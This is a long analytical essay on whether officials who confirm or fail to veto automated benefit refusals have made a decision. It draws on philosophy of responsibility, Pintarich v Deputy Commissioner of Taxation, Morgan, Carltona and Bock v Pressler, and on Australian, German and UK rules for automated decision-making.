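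The agreeing supervisor reads the file at nine, concludes that the claimant fails one of the conditions, and does not press the Stop button. This supervisor answered an open question and acted on the answer by doing nothing. If this didn't count as a decision because there was no click, the office could turn decisions into non-decisions by replacing mandatory sign-off with a veto window, even if the supervisor read the same files and reached the same conclusions.

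**The deferential supervisor** reads the file too, but has never stopped a refusal. Perhaps every refusal so far has been correct, and the supervisor would press Stop if they saw that the system had confused two claimants with the same name. Or perhaps the supervisor would let the refusal through even then.

John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which Clarke discusses, separates these possibilities. They hold that a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own way of responding to reasons. That process must be one that would lead the person to recognise reasons for acting otherwise in an understandable pattern of situations, and to act on them in at least one. A supervisor who has never overridden a recommendation could meet this condition, but one who would let through a refusal addressed to the wrong person seems not to.

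Clarke rejects parts of the theory as an account of responsibility for omissions, but responsiveness still seems a useful test of whether someone decided a case. The test must apply to the time before the supervisor made up their mind. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, describes a man who, once he has decided to do something, does it whatever the consequences. His stubbornness doesn't cast doubt on whether he decided. Similarly, a supervisor who becomes immovable after reading the file may have decided the claim, unless they were already immovable before opening it.

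**The blocked supervisor** does exactly what the agreeing supervisor did. But a manager has secretly set the software to ignore the Stop button on any claim that scores above 80, and this claim scored 87. If the supervisor had pressed Stop, the refusal would have gone out anyway.

A person may be able to decide a matter they have no power to change. Frankfurt argued that people can be morally responsible for what they did even if they could not have done otherwise. He was rejecting a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) links to everyday excuses like "I had no choice". In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and will step in if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as he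 would have been without Black, because Black played no part in what happened. He adds that a machine could take Black's place.

The blocked supervisor's Stop button did not work, but this did not affect what the supervisor did. The supervisor read the same file as the agreeing supervisor, had the same thoughts and left the button alone for the same reason, so if one of them decided the claim, the other did too.

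Frankfurt's example differs, though, because Black would have stopped Jones from *deciding* otherwise, while the dead button would only have stopped the supervisor from *succeeding*. Clarke discusses two cases that differ in this way. In both, John sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. In Sharks, there are sharks in the water that would have eaten him before he reached the child. In Sloth, someone monitoring his thoughts would have prevented him from deciding to help, but nothing would have stopped him from saving the child if he had decided to. Clarke judges that John is responsible for not saving the child in Sloth but not in Sharks, where he may be responsible only for deciding not to help and for not trying.

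Clarke explains the difference by proposing that, roughly, a person is responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. Neither the blocked supervisor nor John in Sharks meets that condition. So the supervisor can be responsible for deciding that the refusal should stand, but isn't responsible for failing to stop it. Clarke makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability, which would cover a supervisor who had asked the manager to disable the button.

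A system closer to Sloth would watch for signs of doubt, such as the cursor moving towards Stop, and respond with a message that reliably changed the supervisor's mind. If the supervisor had no doubts, so the message never appeared, Clarke's condition would not excuse them from responsibility for letting the refusal through.

Not everyone accepts Frankfurt's argument. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one reply, that Jones keeps a thin alternative because he could have avoided giving the early sign Black was waiting for. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories like this shouldn't change the minds of people who already believe the principle. But even someone who keeps the principle can agree that the blocked supervisor made a decision, since the supervisor could have decided to press Stop and could have pressed it,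 although this wouldn't have changed the result.

The verdict changes if the supervisor knows that the button doesn't work and leaves the file unopened for that reason. Frankfurt would replace the principle with one that excuses people who did something *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This supervisor has that excuse, and had nothing to decide about the claim.

### When doing nothing is a decision

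The case for saying that the agreeing supervisor decided the claim can be set out as an argument:

1. The supervisor knew that this refusal would take effect unless they stopped it.
2. The supervisor had the authority to stop it and believed that they could.
3. The supervisor considered whether the claim should fail, and the answer depended on something about the claim.
4. The supervisor settled on letting the refusal stand and left it alone for that reason.
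5. Anyone who meets these conditions has decided the claim, even if the refusal would have gone out without them.

Therefore, the supervisor decided the claim.

Premise 1 requires knowledge of the particular claim. A supervisor may know that four hundred refusals will go out at midnight but have opened only thirty of the files. At most, that supervisor has decided those thirty claims and, separately, whether to let the rest go out unread.

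Premise 2 leaves out how hard it is to press Stop. Simmons would not treat silence as consent if board members had to cut off an arm to object, or would go to prison for objecting, but thinks nervousness about speaking to the chairman is no excuse. Having to write a two-page justification for every stop is somewhere in between. A supervisor who lets a doubtful refusal stand because of this burden has decided something, namely not to write the justification, but may still think that the claimant qualifies.

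Openness to *good* reasons is better understood as a condition for deciding well than as a condition for deciding at all, so premise 3 need not require it. A supervisor who lets through every refusal of a claimant from a certain street and stops most of the others is still deciding claims, though disgracefully. The deferential supervisor who would let anything through is different, because nothing about the claimant affects the result.

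Premise 4 is needed because people can intend something without having decided on it, like the person who gets home and takes out a key. Clarke points out that people can come to intend *not* to do something in the same way. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Clarke's later book, *Omissions*, Clarke also denies that an intentional omission always requires an intention not to act. So a supervisor who truthfully says "I left it alone on purpose" may have done so out of habit, without deciding to.

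The premise also excludes a supervisor who reads the file carefully but is still undecided at midnight. This supervisor has authority, pays attention, understands the file and is open to either outcome, but makes no decision, and the claimant is still refused.

The most direct objection is to premise 5. If the refusal would have gone out even if the supervisor had never been hired, it seems to be the doing of the system or the authority, and the supervisor merely agreed with it. But a judge on a panel of five who joins a unanimous ruling has decided the case, although the other four votes would have been enough. The judge has a recognised role in settling the case, and so does the supervisor if the office really leaves the claim open until midnight. If the manager has disabled the Stop button, the supervisor still makes up their mind about the claim, but the office has already settled its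 outcome.

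## Mental process or outward act: the test in administrative law

A court may have to rule on whether an authority made a decision when the only official who could have made it denies doing so. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia split two to one on this question, over a letter that an official had sent without reading.

### The letter

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office put his debt at $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. Pintarich's accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to an official in Hobart.

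The official and Pintarich spoke by phone in early December and seem to have come away with different ideas of what they had agreed. According to the official's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich remembered the official saying that after a payment by February "it will all be over and done with", and asked for this in writing to take to the bank.

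On 8 December the official keyed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. The letter went out from another location before the official had seen it. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. This was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. The official later testified that the sentence about interest shouldn't have been there, and couldn't explain how it got there.

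Pintarich's bank lent money on the basis of the letter, and Pintarich paid on 30 January 2015. In February the official told the accountant that the request about the interest was still under review. The office refused most of the request in May, told Pintarich in August that the letter had been "issued in error", and agreed in May 2016 to waive part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had no power to make the 2016 decision because it had already waived nearly all the interest in December 2014. Both sides accepted that if the letter was a decision to waive the interest, the office couldn't decide again.

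The office pointed out that Pintarich had some warning. Between the letter and the payment, it had sent several statements of account showing a growing balance. But the statements don't prove much, since the full debt would have been outstanding until Pintarich paid the agreed sum.

Justice Tracey of the Federal Court of Australia was the first to hear *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). He called it "a most unusual application" and dismissed it.

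### A conclusion and an act

Justice Tracey had not thought the letter was about waiving interest at all. The three appeal judges disagreed. Read naturally, they said, it was an offer to settle the whole debt, interest included. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires two things:

- someone reaches a conclusion by a mental process
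- an outward act expresses that conclusion.

The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The official hadn't felt able to decide the matter because, under an internal policy, officials at that level were not to waive more than $75,000, although the official's legal authority had no limit.

The official had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. The majority treated the payment date as a separate matter, so this did not count as a conclusion about the interest.

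They took the two elements from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry for processing, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more submissions. Justice Finn held that the submissions came too late, because making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an overt act that makes it final, and the member had done both.

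The dispute in *Semunigus* was about the overt act, since nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case. Finn offered his description of a decision only "for present purposes". The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged this, but saw no reason why a general description of deciding shouldn't apply to waiving interest.

That seems a weak basis for holding that a letter from the tax office was not a decision, particularly as another court had already declined to read *Semunigus* so strictly. In *Polo Enterprises*, a Western Australian case from 2015, two organisers applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court held that the local council, by granting one application, had also refused the other, whether or not it had considered refusing it. Chief Justice Martin warned against reading *Semunigus* to mean that a decision always requires mental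 engagement. The majority in *Pintarich* accepted the warning but thought the polo case was unusual, because granting one application necessarily ruled out the other. The majority therefore applied the mental-process test as a general rule with exceptions.

The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 because it thought the appeal was too unlikely to succeed, according to Huggins's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018).

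### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed that Finn had described what deciding usually involves. But when judges discuss what a decision is, they are normally trying to tell valid decisions from invalid ones, whereas Kerr was looking for the minimum that both have in common. Kerr thought this minimum depended on the context, and that a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the authority's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision.

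The letter to Pintarich met both conditions. The tax office had assigned the request to an official with the authority to grant it. The official discussed it with Pintarich and deliberately used the template to produce a letter. Nothing should have alerted Pintarich that the letter was not what it seemed. Kerr concluded that the official had made a decision, though not the one the official intended to make.

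Kerr compared this to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking. A court order is likewise a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge meant, and courts have a "slip rule" for correcting such mistakes. The official must still have authority, so someone who gets a tax demand from a dog catcher can safely ignore it.

Kerr also objected that the tax office was being selective. The office accepted that the letter contained a decision about when Pintarich could pay, but denied that it contained one about how much.

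In the best-known part of the dissent, Kerr wrote that the "legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," because government departments already used automated systems to make bulk decisions, with people involved only if someone asked for a review. If every decision requires a person to reach a conclusion, none of those automated results is a decision unless a statute makes it one.

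This goes further than the case required. The official in *Pintarich* did quite a lot, and Kerr's reasoning relies on what an authorised person did in the course of their job. It is less clear what Kerr's test implies when no person acts.

### Applying both tests to the benefits office

The careful officer, who read the file and concluded that the claimant failed a condition, made a decision on either test.

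The officer who pressed Confirm out of habit is in much the same position as the tax official. There is a refusal letter, but nobody reached a conclusion about the claim. The majority would presumably find no decision, and Kerr would find one.

A harder case for the majority's test is the quick officer, who thought 87 was high enough and confirmed the refusal without opening the file. A court could say that a conclusion about whether to confirm can't replace one about whether the claimant is eligible, just as a conclusion about the payment date couldn't replace one about the interest. The majority also relied on Justice Tracey's finding that the tax official had not attended to the application or the reasons given for it, and the same is true of the quick officer.

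But the tax official did not know that the letter dealt with interest, while the quick officer knew that pressing Confirm would refuse the claim and intended to refuse it. The majority didn't say how much thought a conclusion requires. "The score is high, so refuse" is poor reasoning, but it is a mental process that ends in a conclusion. A court would probably accept that the quick officer made a decision, and then ask whether it was lawful.

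Suppose instead that the office uses a veto window and the supervisor sleeps through it. Under the majority's test there is no decision, because nobody reached a conclusion. The answer to both of Kerr's questions is yes, because refusals normally go out at midnight and look like decisions. But no authorised person acted that night, so Kerr could find a decision only by treating the sending of the letter as the authority's own act. The remarks about automated systems suggest that view but don't establish it.

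All of these refusals could arrive as identical letters, so under the majority's test a claimant can't tell from the letter whether the authority has decided the claim.

### Letting an authority disown its letter

The majority accepted that their ruling might seem unfair and might make people less sure they could rely on official letters, but they thought the problem would be rare. They also noted that an authority would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect a conclusion anyone had reached.

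The second point is less reassuring than it looks, because the authority holds the evidence. In *Pintarich*, the evidence came largely from the official's own testimony and notes. If a benefits authority wanted to withdraw a grant that an officer had confirmed out of habit, it could use a log showing ninety approvals at five seconds each to help prove that nobody had made a decision. The less carefully its officers reviewed grants, the more easily the authority could withdraw them. A refused claimant could use the same log to argue that the authority still owed them a decision, but would first have to know that the log existed and obtain it.

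Kerr doubted that such cases would be rare, since people and automated systems increasingly depend on each other. Huggins agrees, and adds that faults in code or data make such errors likely. After the ruling, an Australian senator asked the tax office how it would assure taxpayers that they could rely on its letters. A senior official agreed that the affair looked bad and promised steps to make the office's computer-generated letters reliable, but taxpayers can't enforce that promise.

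People like Pintarich may have other legal arguments even under the mental-process test. Pintarich might have argued that the letter and the payment formed a contract, or that the tax office was estopped, meaning legally bound by a statement Pintarich had relied on. Pintarich's lawyers raised these arguments only when the appeal judges asked about them. The court refused to consider them because the tax office would have run its case differently had it known about them earlier, though Kerr thought they were "not without potential merit".

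### When the output is plainly wrong

The outward-act test also has drawbacks. If a software fault adds a zero to a benefit of 103 a week, the officer confirms the figure, and the claimant receives a letter awarding 1,030, then under this test the authority has made that award and needs a lawful way to undo it. The same fault might have affected thousands of letters. In *Pintarich*, holding the office to its letter would have cost the public more than $300,000 in interest that nobody had chosen to give up.

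Kerr's test gives some protection against this because it depends partly on whether anything should have put the recipient on notice. A claimant who gets ten times the normal rate should realise that something is wrong. The protection is weaker if the fault turns 103 into 130.

Under the outward-act test, a mistaken refusal also counts as a decision. The claimant then has something to appeal against, but the refusal stands until someone sets it aside, and any time limit for appealing may already be running. Under the mental-process test, the claim would still be open.

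One way to reduce these problems is to ask separately whether there was a decision and whether it was valid. The tax legislation allowed the Commissioner to waive interest of this kind only if satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as that special circumstances made the waiver fair. The official wasn't satisfied that any of them were met, so the tax office could have argued that the letter was a decision but an unlawful one. Since the 2002 High Court case *Bhardwaj*, Australian authorities have sometimes been able to treat a seriously flawed decision as having no legal effect, and to decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to make this argument and did not give reasons.

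This seems a better place to deal with the lack of thought. If an authorised officer refuses a claim without considering it, people would ordinarily say that the officer decided badly, and would find it odd to hear that nothing had been decided. An authority that wanted to avoid being bound by its own letter would have to admit a legal error and let a court examine it. Pintarich might still have lost, because the tax office might have persuaded the court that the error was serious enough to invalidate the decision.

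### Whether a decision is final

Another Australian test depends on how far a process has gone. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court held that people can generally challenge a decision under the federal judicial review statute only if it is "final or operative and determinative" of an issue, at least in a practical sense. A conclusion reached on the way to a later decision doesn't usually qualify.

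An officer can pass one test without passing the other. If the careful officer concludes that the claimant has too much in savings but still has to check whether an exception applies, that conclusion came from a mental process but isn't final. The habitual officer gave a final refusal without thinking about the claim.

Justice Tracey had drawn on cases about the *Bond* test to determine whether the tax official had made a decision. All three appeal judges thought those cases gave little or no help. The letter to Pintarich clearly looked final, and the question was whether it reflected a decision.

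The *Bond* test matters more for the recommendation itself. "Refuse, risk 87 of 100" would normally be a step towards a decision, since nothing happens to the claimant until an officer presses Confirm. But where officers confirm every recommendation, the words "in a practical sense" allow an argument that the recommendation is itself a decision.

### Laws that name a decision-maker

A legislature can remove the need for a mental process by enacting a deeming provision, which treats a computer's result as the decision of a particular official or body. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows computer programs to make decisions that count as those of the government agency that registers business names. If a program rejects a name, the agency has made a decision even if no staff member considered it.

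Such provisions have become common. Huggins cites a journalist's count of 29 across 11 federal agencies in July 2017. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that there were 46 by 2024 in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a Human Technology Institute submission to the Australian Senate.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts federal legislation and advises departments on writing it. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a department needs express legal authority before a system can make administrative decisions under legislation. The law must also nominate, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The guidance at first requires a "natural person" (a human being), but then allows an agency with its own legal personality to be nominated.

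A deeming provision makes the head of the agency answerable for a refusal without anyone having to claim that the head read the file, and it gives the claimant a decision to challenge. It doesn't make the refusal correct or fair, and OPC reminds departments that automated systems must still comply with the ordinary principles of administrative law.

These provisions are hard to apply when an officer confirms a program's recommendation. OPC counts a system that recommends a decision as a form of automated decision-making, but requires express legal authority only if the system makes the decision. Suppose a benefits statute deems any decision that a program makes to be the authority's own, and the office then has an officer confirm each refusal, which the officer does out of habit. The program only recommended the refusal, so the deeming provision may not apply. The officer reached no conclusion,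 so on the majority's test in *Pintarich* the officer made no decision either. The authority therefore seems to have made no decision, although it would have made one if the program had issued the refusal without an officer.

A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by holding that the program had made the decision in substance. The difficulty doesn't arise on Kerr's test, because the officer's click is enough.

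### Where reform stands in Australia

The case for replacing dozens of separate provisions with a general law comes largely from Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. In 2023, a Royal Commission into the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025. It was still considering the framework in August 2025, when the Attorney-General's Department published a summary of the consultation, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025).

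There is still no such framework. In July 2026 the government listed one among its AI safety priorities, with the Attorney-General in charge (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). In September a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing, according to an article on the website of the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026).

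Chaney had just introduced her own bill, on 7 September. According to the summary on OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, it would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements and require them to let people override high-risk systems (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The site lists no progress since she introduced the bill, and the government is unlikely to support it.

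Meanwhile, Parliament has authorised more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), one of the country's largest social programmes, which funds support for people with disabilities. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* that a bill to reform the scheme passed both houses in August 2026 and became law on 20 August. The government's outline of the bill, the *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (Parliament of Australia, 2026), lists automated decision-making among the bill's measures, along with "protections and requirements" for its use.

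In their analysis of the bill as introduced, Brennan and colleagues objected most strongly to a clause on computer programs whose operation involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a "state of mind". As far as they knew, no earlier Australian law had expressly authorised automating discretionary decisions. The clause also answers the majority in *Pintarich*, because if a decision requires a mental process, Parliament can provide that a program may have one.

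That version of the bill also let only the head of the NDIS agency replace a program's result with a better one. The head could not delegate this power, so staff who spotted a mistake could not have corrected it themselves.

The same submission describes a planned tool for assessing a person's support needs. Staff would interview the person and enter the answers, and the tool would generate a funding plan. Staff could not amend the plan, though they could ask for a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency said this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that human involvement makes a process less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome.

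By contrast, the Senate had passed an aged care bill to ensure that a similar assessment tool would "support, not replace" the judgement of human assessors, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The lower house had not passed the bill when that report was published in July.

### Germany's earlier argument

German lawyers began arguing about machine-made decisions almost sixty years before *Pintarich*. The central concept in German administrative law is the administrative act, a measure by which an authority settles an individual case with direct legal effect on someone outside the authority. In 1959 the legal scholar Karl Zeidler argued that notices produced by machines lacked the human will that an administrative act needs, and proposed a separate category for them, the *Verwaltungsfabrikat*, or "administrative product".

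Hans Peter Bull argued in a 1964 book on administration by machines that machine-made notices were ordinary administrative acts of the authority that used the machine. Luhmann, who saw a decision as a kind of communication, published a study of law and automation in 1966. He connected automation with rules of the form "if these facts, then this result", which a machine can apply without weighing anything. German law came to treat machine-made notices as administrative acts.

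Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, confirms this. An authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code instead allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. A benefits office could therefore automate a check on the claimant's age fairly easily, but a risk score of 87 might itself be a reason for an official to look at the file.

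German legislation also deals with the errors that cause problems under the outward-act test. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an administrative act takes effect as the authority announces it to the person, so an official's unexpressed intention doesn't change it. The authority may correct obvious errors at any time. It may also withdraw an unlawful grant of money, but not to the extent that the recipient relied on the grant and deserves protection.

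Tax and social benefits have separate codes with broadly similar rules. A German court would therefore probably accept that a letter like Pintarich's was an administrative act, and focus on whether the mistake was obvious and how far the taxpayer had relied on it. Those questions seem closer to what the two sides in *Pintarich* were arguing about than whether an official had reached a conclusion.

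### The British regulator's definition

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 takes a third approach. Its definition of a decision requires "consideration or analysis", which resembles a mental-process test, but software can do the analysis. In one example, a lettings platform blocks someone from renting an expensive property after checking their rental history, ratings from past landlords and payment behaviour. The ICO calls this a decision because the system evaluated information about the person.

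Unlike *Bond*, the definition doesn't require finality. The guidance even treats a video service's choice of what to recommend as a decision, though usually not a significant one. The ICO can define the word this broadly because the data protection safeguards also depend on how significant the effect is and how far a human was involved. A court that used the same definition to decide what people can appeal against would face many more appeals.

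The ICO's exception for systems that only apply a rule a human has already set depends on distinguishing fixed rules from judgement. Australian and German lawyers draw the same distinction but use it differently. In Germany, section 35a lets a machine issue an administrative act only if no judgement is involved. In Australia, OPC tells departments to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating decisions that may involve judgement or discretion. If a program refuses a claimant who is under the minimum age, a German lawyer could call the refusal a fully automated administrative act, while the ICO would say that a person decided it when they set the rule.

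A rule set in advance can count as someone's decision about a later case only if they meant it to cover cases of that kind. The ICO's example of a payment terminal meets this condition because the shop wanted to reject every card of a certain type. Someone must also have written the sentence about interest in the tax office's template, long before Pintarich's case came up, but that person had not decided to waive Pintarich's interest, and the official who used the template didn't know the sentence was there.

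## Following advice, dictation and rubber-stamping before computers

Officials and lawyers signed off on other people's conclusions long before software produced any. A minister signs what civil servants have drafted, and a debt-collection lawyer signs what clerks have prepared. When the people affected complained that the signatory hadn't really considered the matter, courts had to decide how much of the work a signatory could leave to others.

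### Taking advice and taking orders

H Lavender and Son wanted to extract minerals from farmland. The local authority refused planning permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing and Local Government. He had a policy of not releasing land of that kind while the Minister of Agriculture objected, and he dismissed the appeal because of that minister's objection.

In the 1970 case of *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government*, Mr Justice Willis set aside the housing minister's refusal of planning permission because the Minister of Agriculture had, in effect, decided the appeal. Courts don't interfere with a minister's planning policies as such, but a minister can't let a policy dictate how to use a discretion.

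The Minister of Housing could lawfully have asked for the other minister's view, given it great weight and even agreed with it every time. The fault was that once the other minister objected, nothing the company said about the site could have changed the result. Lawyers call this acting under dictation, even though nobody had given the Minister of Housing an order and he had adopted the policy himself.

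The benefits officer who resolved last month to accept every score above 80 is in a similar position. The policy is probably lawful as a starting point, as long as the officer would still listen to a claimant with a good reason for different treatment. It becomes dictation if no reason would count. Whether it is dictation doesn't depend on the override rate, since an officer who considers every claim and always agrees with the system is still only taking advice.

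The court set aside the minister's refusal of the appeal because of how he had reached it. Willis did not hold that the minister had made no decision.

A later dispute involved a performance assessment, which is closer to a score. The London borough of Ealing objected when the Audit Commission, which graded English councils, planned to use another body's assessment in grading it. According to a note on *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* and the cases that cite it, the court held in 2005 that using the assessment was proper where the other body had the appropriate skills. A benefits authority could rely on that ruling to defend its use of a risk score, but it would need some evidence that the system assessed risk well.

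### Officials who decide in a minister's name

In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a food factory challenged a wartime requisition handled by a civil servant. They argued that the people who held the legal power had never considered the factory. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, thought this didn't matter, because ministers have far too many functions to perform them all personally. Officials perform them instead, and in law the official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

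A minister can therefore decide, in law, to take over a factory the minister has never heard of. But *Carltona* settles only whose decision it is. An official had considered the requisition, and the doctrine attributed that official's decision to the minister. If the benefits officer who confirms refusals out of habit works for a government department, *Carltona* can attribute the officer's act to the minister, but nobody will have considered the case.

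The argument from workload applies even better to a department with a million claims than it did to a wartime ministry, but the argument from responsibility is weaker when software takes the civil servant's place. Parliament can ask a minister why a junior clerk had charge of an important file, and the minister can ask the clerk. If software handled the file, the minister can ask only the people who built it, bought it or set its threshold, none of whom considered the claim. Australian legislators have been passing express provisions for computer-made decisions, which suggests that they don't want to rely on a doctrine about officials.

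### "The one who decides must hear"

A few years before *Carltona*, American courts heard a challenge to a decision by a cabinet member who had left most of the analysis to staff. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The statute required a "full hearing" first. The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from private conversations with employees. The trial court struck out these allegations.

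In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), market agencies alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence or arguments. The trial court struck out these allegations, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," so if the allegations were true, the agencies hadn't had the hearing the statute promised.

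Hughes meant that the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise the evidence" behind them. The Secretary didn't have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it. But an order would be invalid if an assistant had done all the considering and the Secretary had only signed. If the law allowed the Secretary to delegate the whole job, which the U.S. Supreme Court left open, the assistant would have to make the order as well. *Morgan* differs in this from *Carltona*, which lets an official do the thinking and the minister take the credit or blame.

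The case went back for trial, where the Secretary frankly described what he had done. The record ran to about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and he had read parts of it to get the general idea. He had taken home and read the agencies' written arguments and the transcript of the oral argument, and had discussed the 180 proposed findings with officials of the bureau that drafted them. He accepted the findings, except that he changed some of the rates. He testified that the order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

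The Secretary did far more than the quick benefits officer and still lost, though it isn't entirely clear why. The main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and agreed that courts shouldn't probe his mental processes if he had given the required hearing. The hearing was unfair because the bureau that wrote the findings had also prosecuted the case, and the agencies saw the findings only when the order arrived.

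Five weeks later, when the government asked for a rehearing, the U.S. Supreme Court refused and explained its ruling rather differently. It now stressed that the Secretary had not made the necessary findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". If unfairness to the agencies was the whole problem, showing them the draft findings and letting them reply might have solved it. If the Secretary also had to appraise the evidence himself, it wouldn't have. (In yet another round of the dispute, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court discouraged questioning decision-makers about their thinking.)

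The agencies' lawyers proposed a limit on sifting that seems right to me even though the Court didn't adopt it in those terms.

They argued that staff may condense the evidence, but when it supports competing conclusions, staff must put both sides to the decision-maker and not choose between them. A benefits officer can appraise a note that the claimant's savings are disputed, with the figures on each side, but has nothing to appraise in "Refuse, risk 87 of 100".

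Software that summarises a file falls somewhere in between. The UK Home Office has such tools for asylum cases, and Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines them under public law, data protection law and equality law. An official who reads a good summary has probably considered the evidence in the *Morgan* sense. But if the summary leaves out the one fact that helps the applicant, the official cannot appraise that fact without going back to the interview.

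### Four seconds and a signature

American debt-collection cases contain figures showing how little a signatory can do. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors from misleading people, including by falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer.

Philip Jackson was the part-time general counsel of a collection agency that sent computerised letters to about a million debtors a year on behalf of a magazine seller. One went to Christ Clomon, who allegedly owed $9.42. Jackson had approved the standard letter and the procedure for sending it, and each copy carried a facsimile of his signature, but he saw neither Clomon's letter nor her file. In *Clomon v. Jackson*, the appeal court ruled against him. Judge Cabranes (1993) wrote in the court's opinion that a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case.

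Jackson was much like the programmer in Bygrave's argument, who settles how a system will treat people without having heard of any of them. The court also listed things Jackson hadn't done, including approving particular letters on others' recommendations. This suggests approving a recommendation might have been enough, but leaves open how much thought the approval needed.

Judge McNulty (2014) addressed this question directly in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*. Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Software and staff without legal training checked the client's data for problems such as a bankruptcy or a bad address, then filled in a standard complaint. The complaint went into a queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. One of Gulko's screens showed the complaint, and the other showed the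 basic data and any warnings. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature.

Bock's complaint was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten, an override rate of about 1.5%.

McNulty held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it. Gulko had done neither. The complaint began by alleging that Pressler's client now owned Bock's account, but nobody at the firm had looked at the document that transferred the account or read the credit card agreement.

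The ten rejections show that Gulko was willing to say no. But he was comparing names and amounts on two screens, which let him catch a wrong figure but not a claim that lacked legal support. The time he spent wasn't decisive by itself either. McNulty might have given it less weight if Gulko had learned what was in the key documents some other way, as a benefits officer might by reading the file the day before.

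Pressler objected that nothing in the complaint was false, and Bock had in fact settled the debt for $3,000. McNulty thought the complaint was still misleading because it implied that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved. The firm also argued that consumer debt cases are simple enough for forms and computers. This is a better objection, since a careful review of a simple claim may be short, but even a simple claim fails if the client doesn't own the debt.

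Another argument was for leaving the matter to the courts' own rules, which already govern what lawyers file. Once a debtor is in court, a judge can throw out a bad claim. McNulty called the policy arguments "by no means frivolous", but thought the wording of the Act did not allow an exception.

Pressler appealed. insideARM's *CFPB files amicus brief in FDCPA case* reported that the US consumer finance regulator supported Bock, arguing that four seconds was too little "under any conceivable standard". The appeal court didn't rule on that. In 2016 it set the judgment aside and asked McNulty to consider whether Bock had suffered a concrete enough injury to sue, a requirement the Supreme Court had just clarified. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017), McNulty found that he had and restored the $1,000 judgment. That October the court rejected a further attempt by the firm,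 according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court rejects debt collectors bid for second bite at the apple* (2017). The Supreme Court tightened the injury requirement again in *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), so a debtor like Bock might now find it harder to sue in federal court.

Gulko had admitted how little he looked at, but other lawyers have successfully defended fast, automated work. The law firm Orrick (2023) described a case in which a debtor pointed out that several steps in a lawyer's review were automated, done by non-lawyers or possible in very little time. The federal appeal court in New York held that this didn't refute the lawyer's statement that he had done a meaningful legal analysis.

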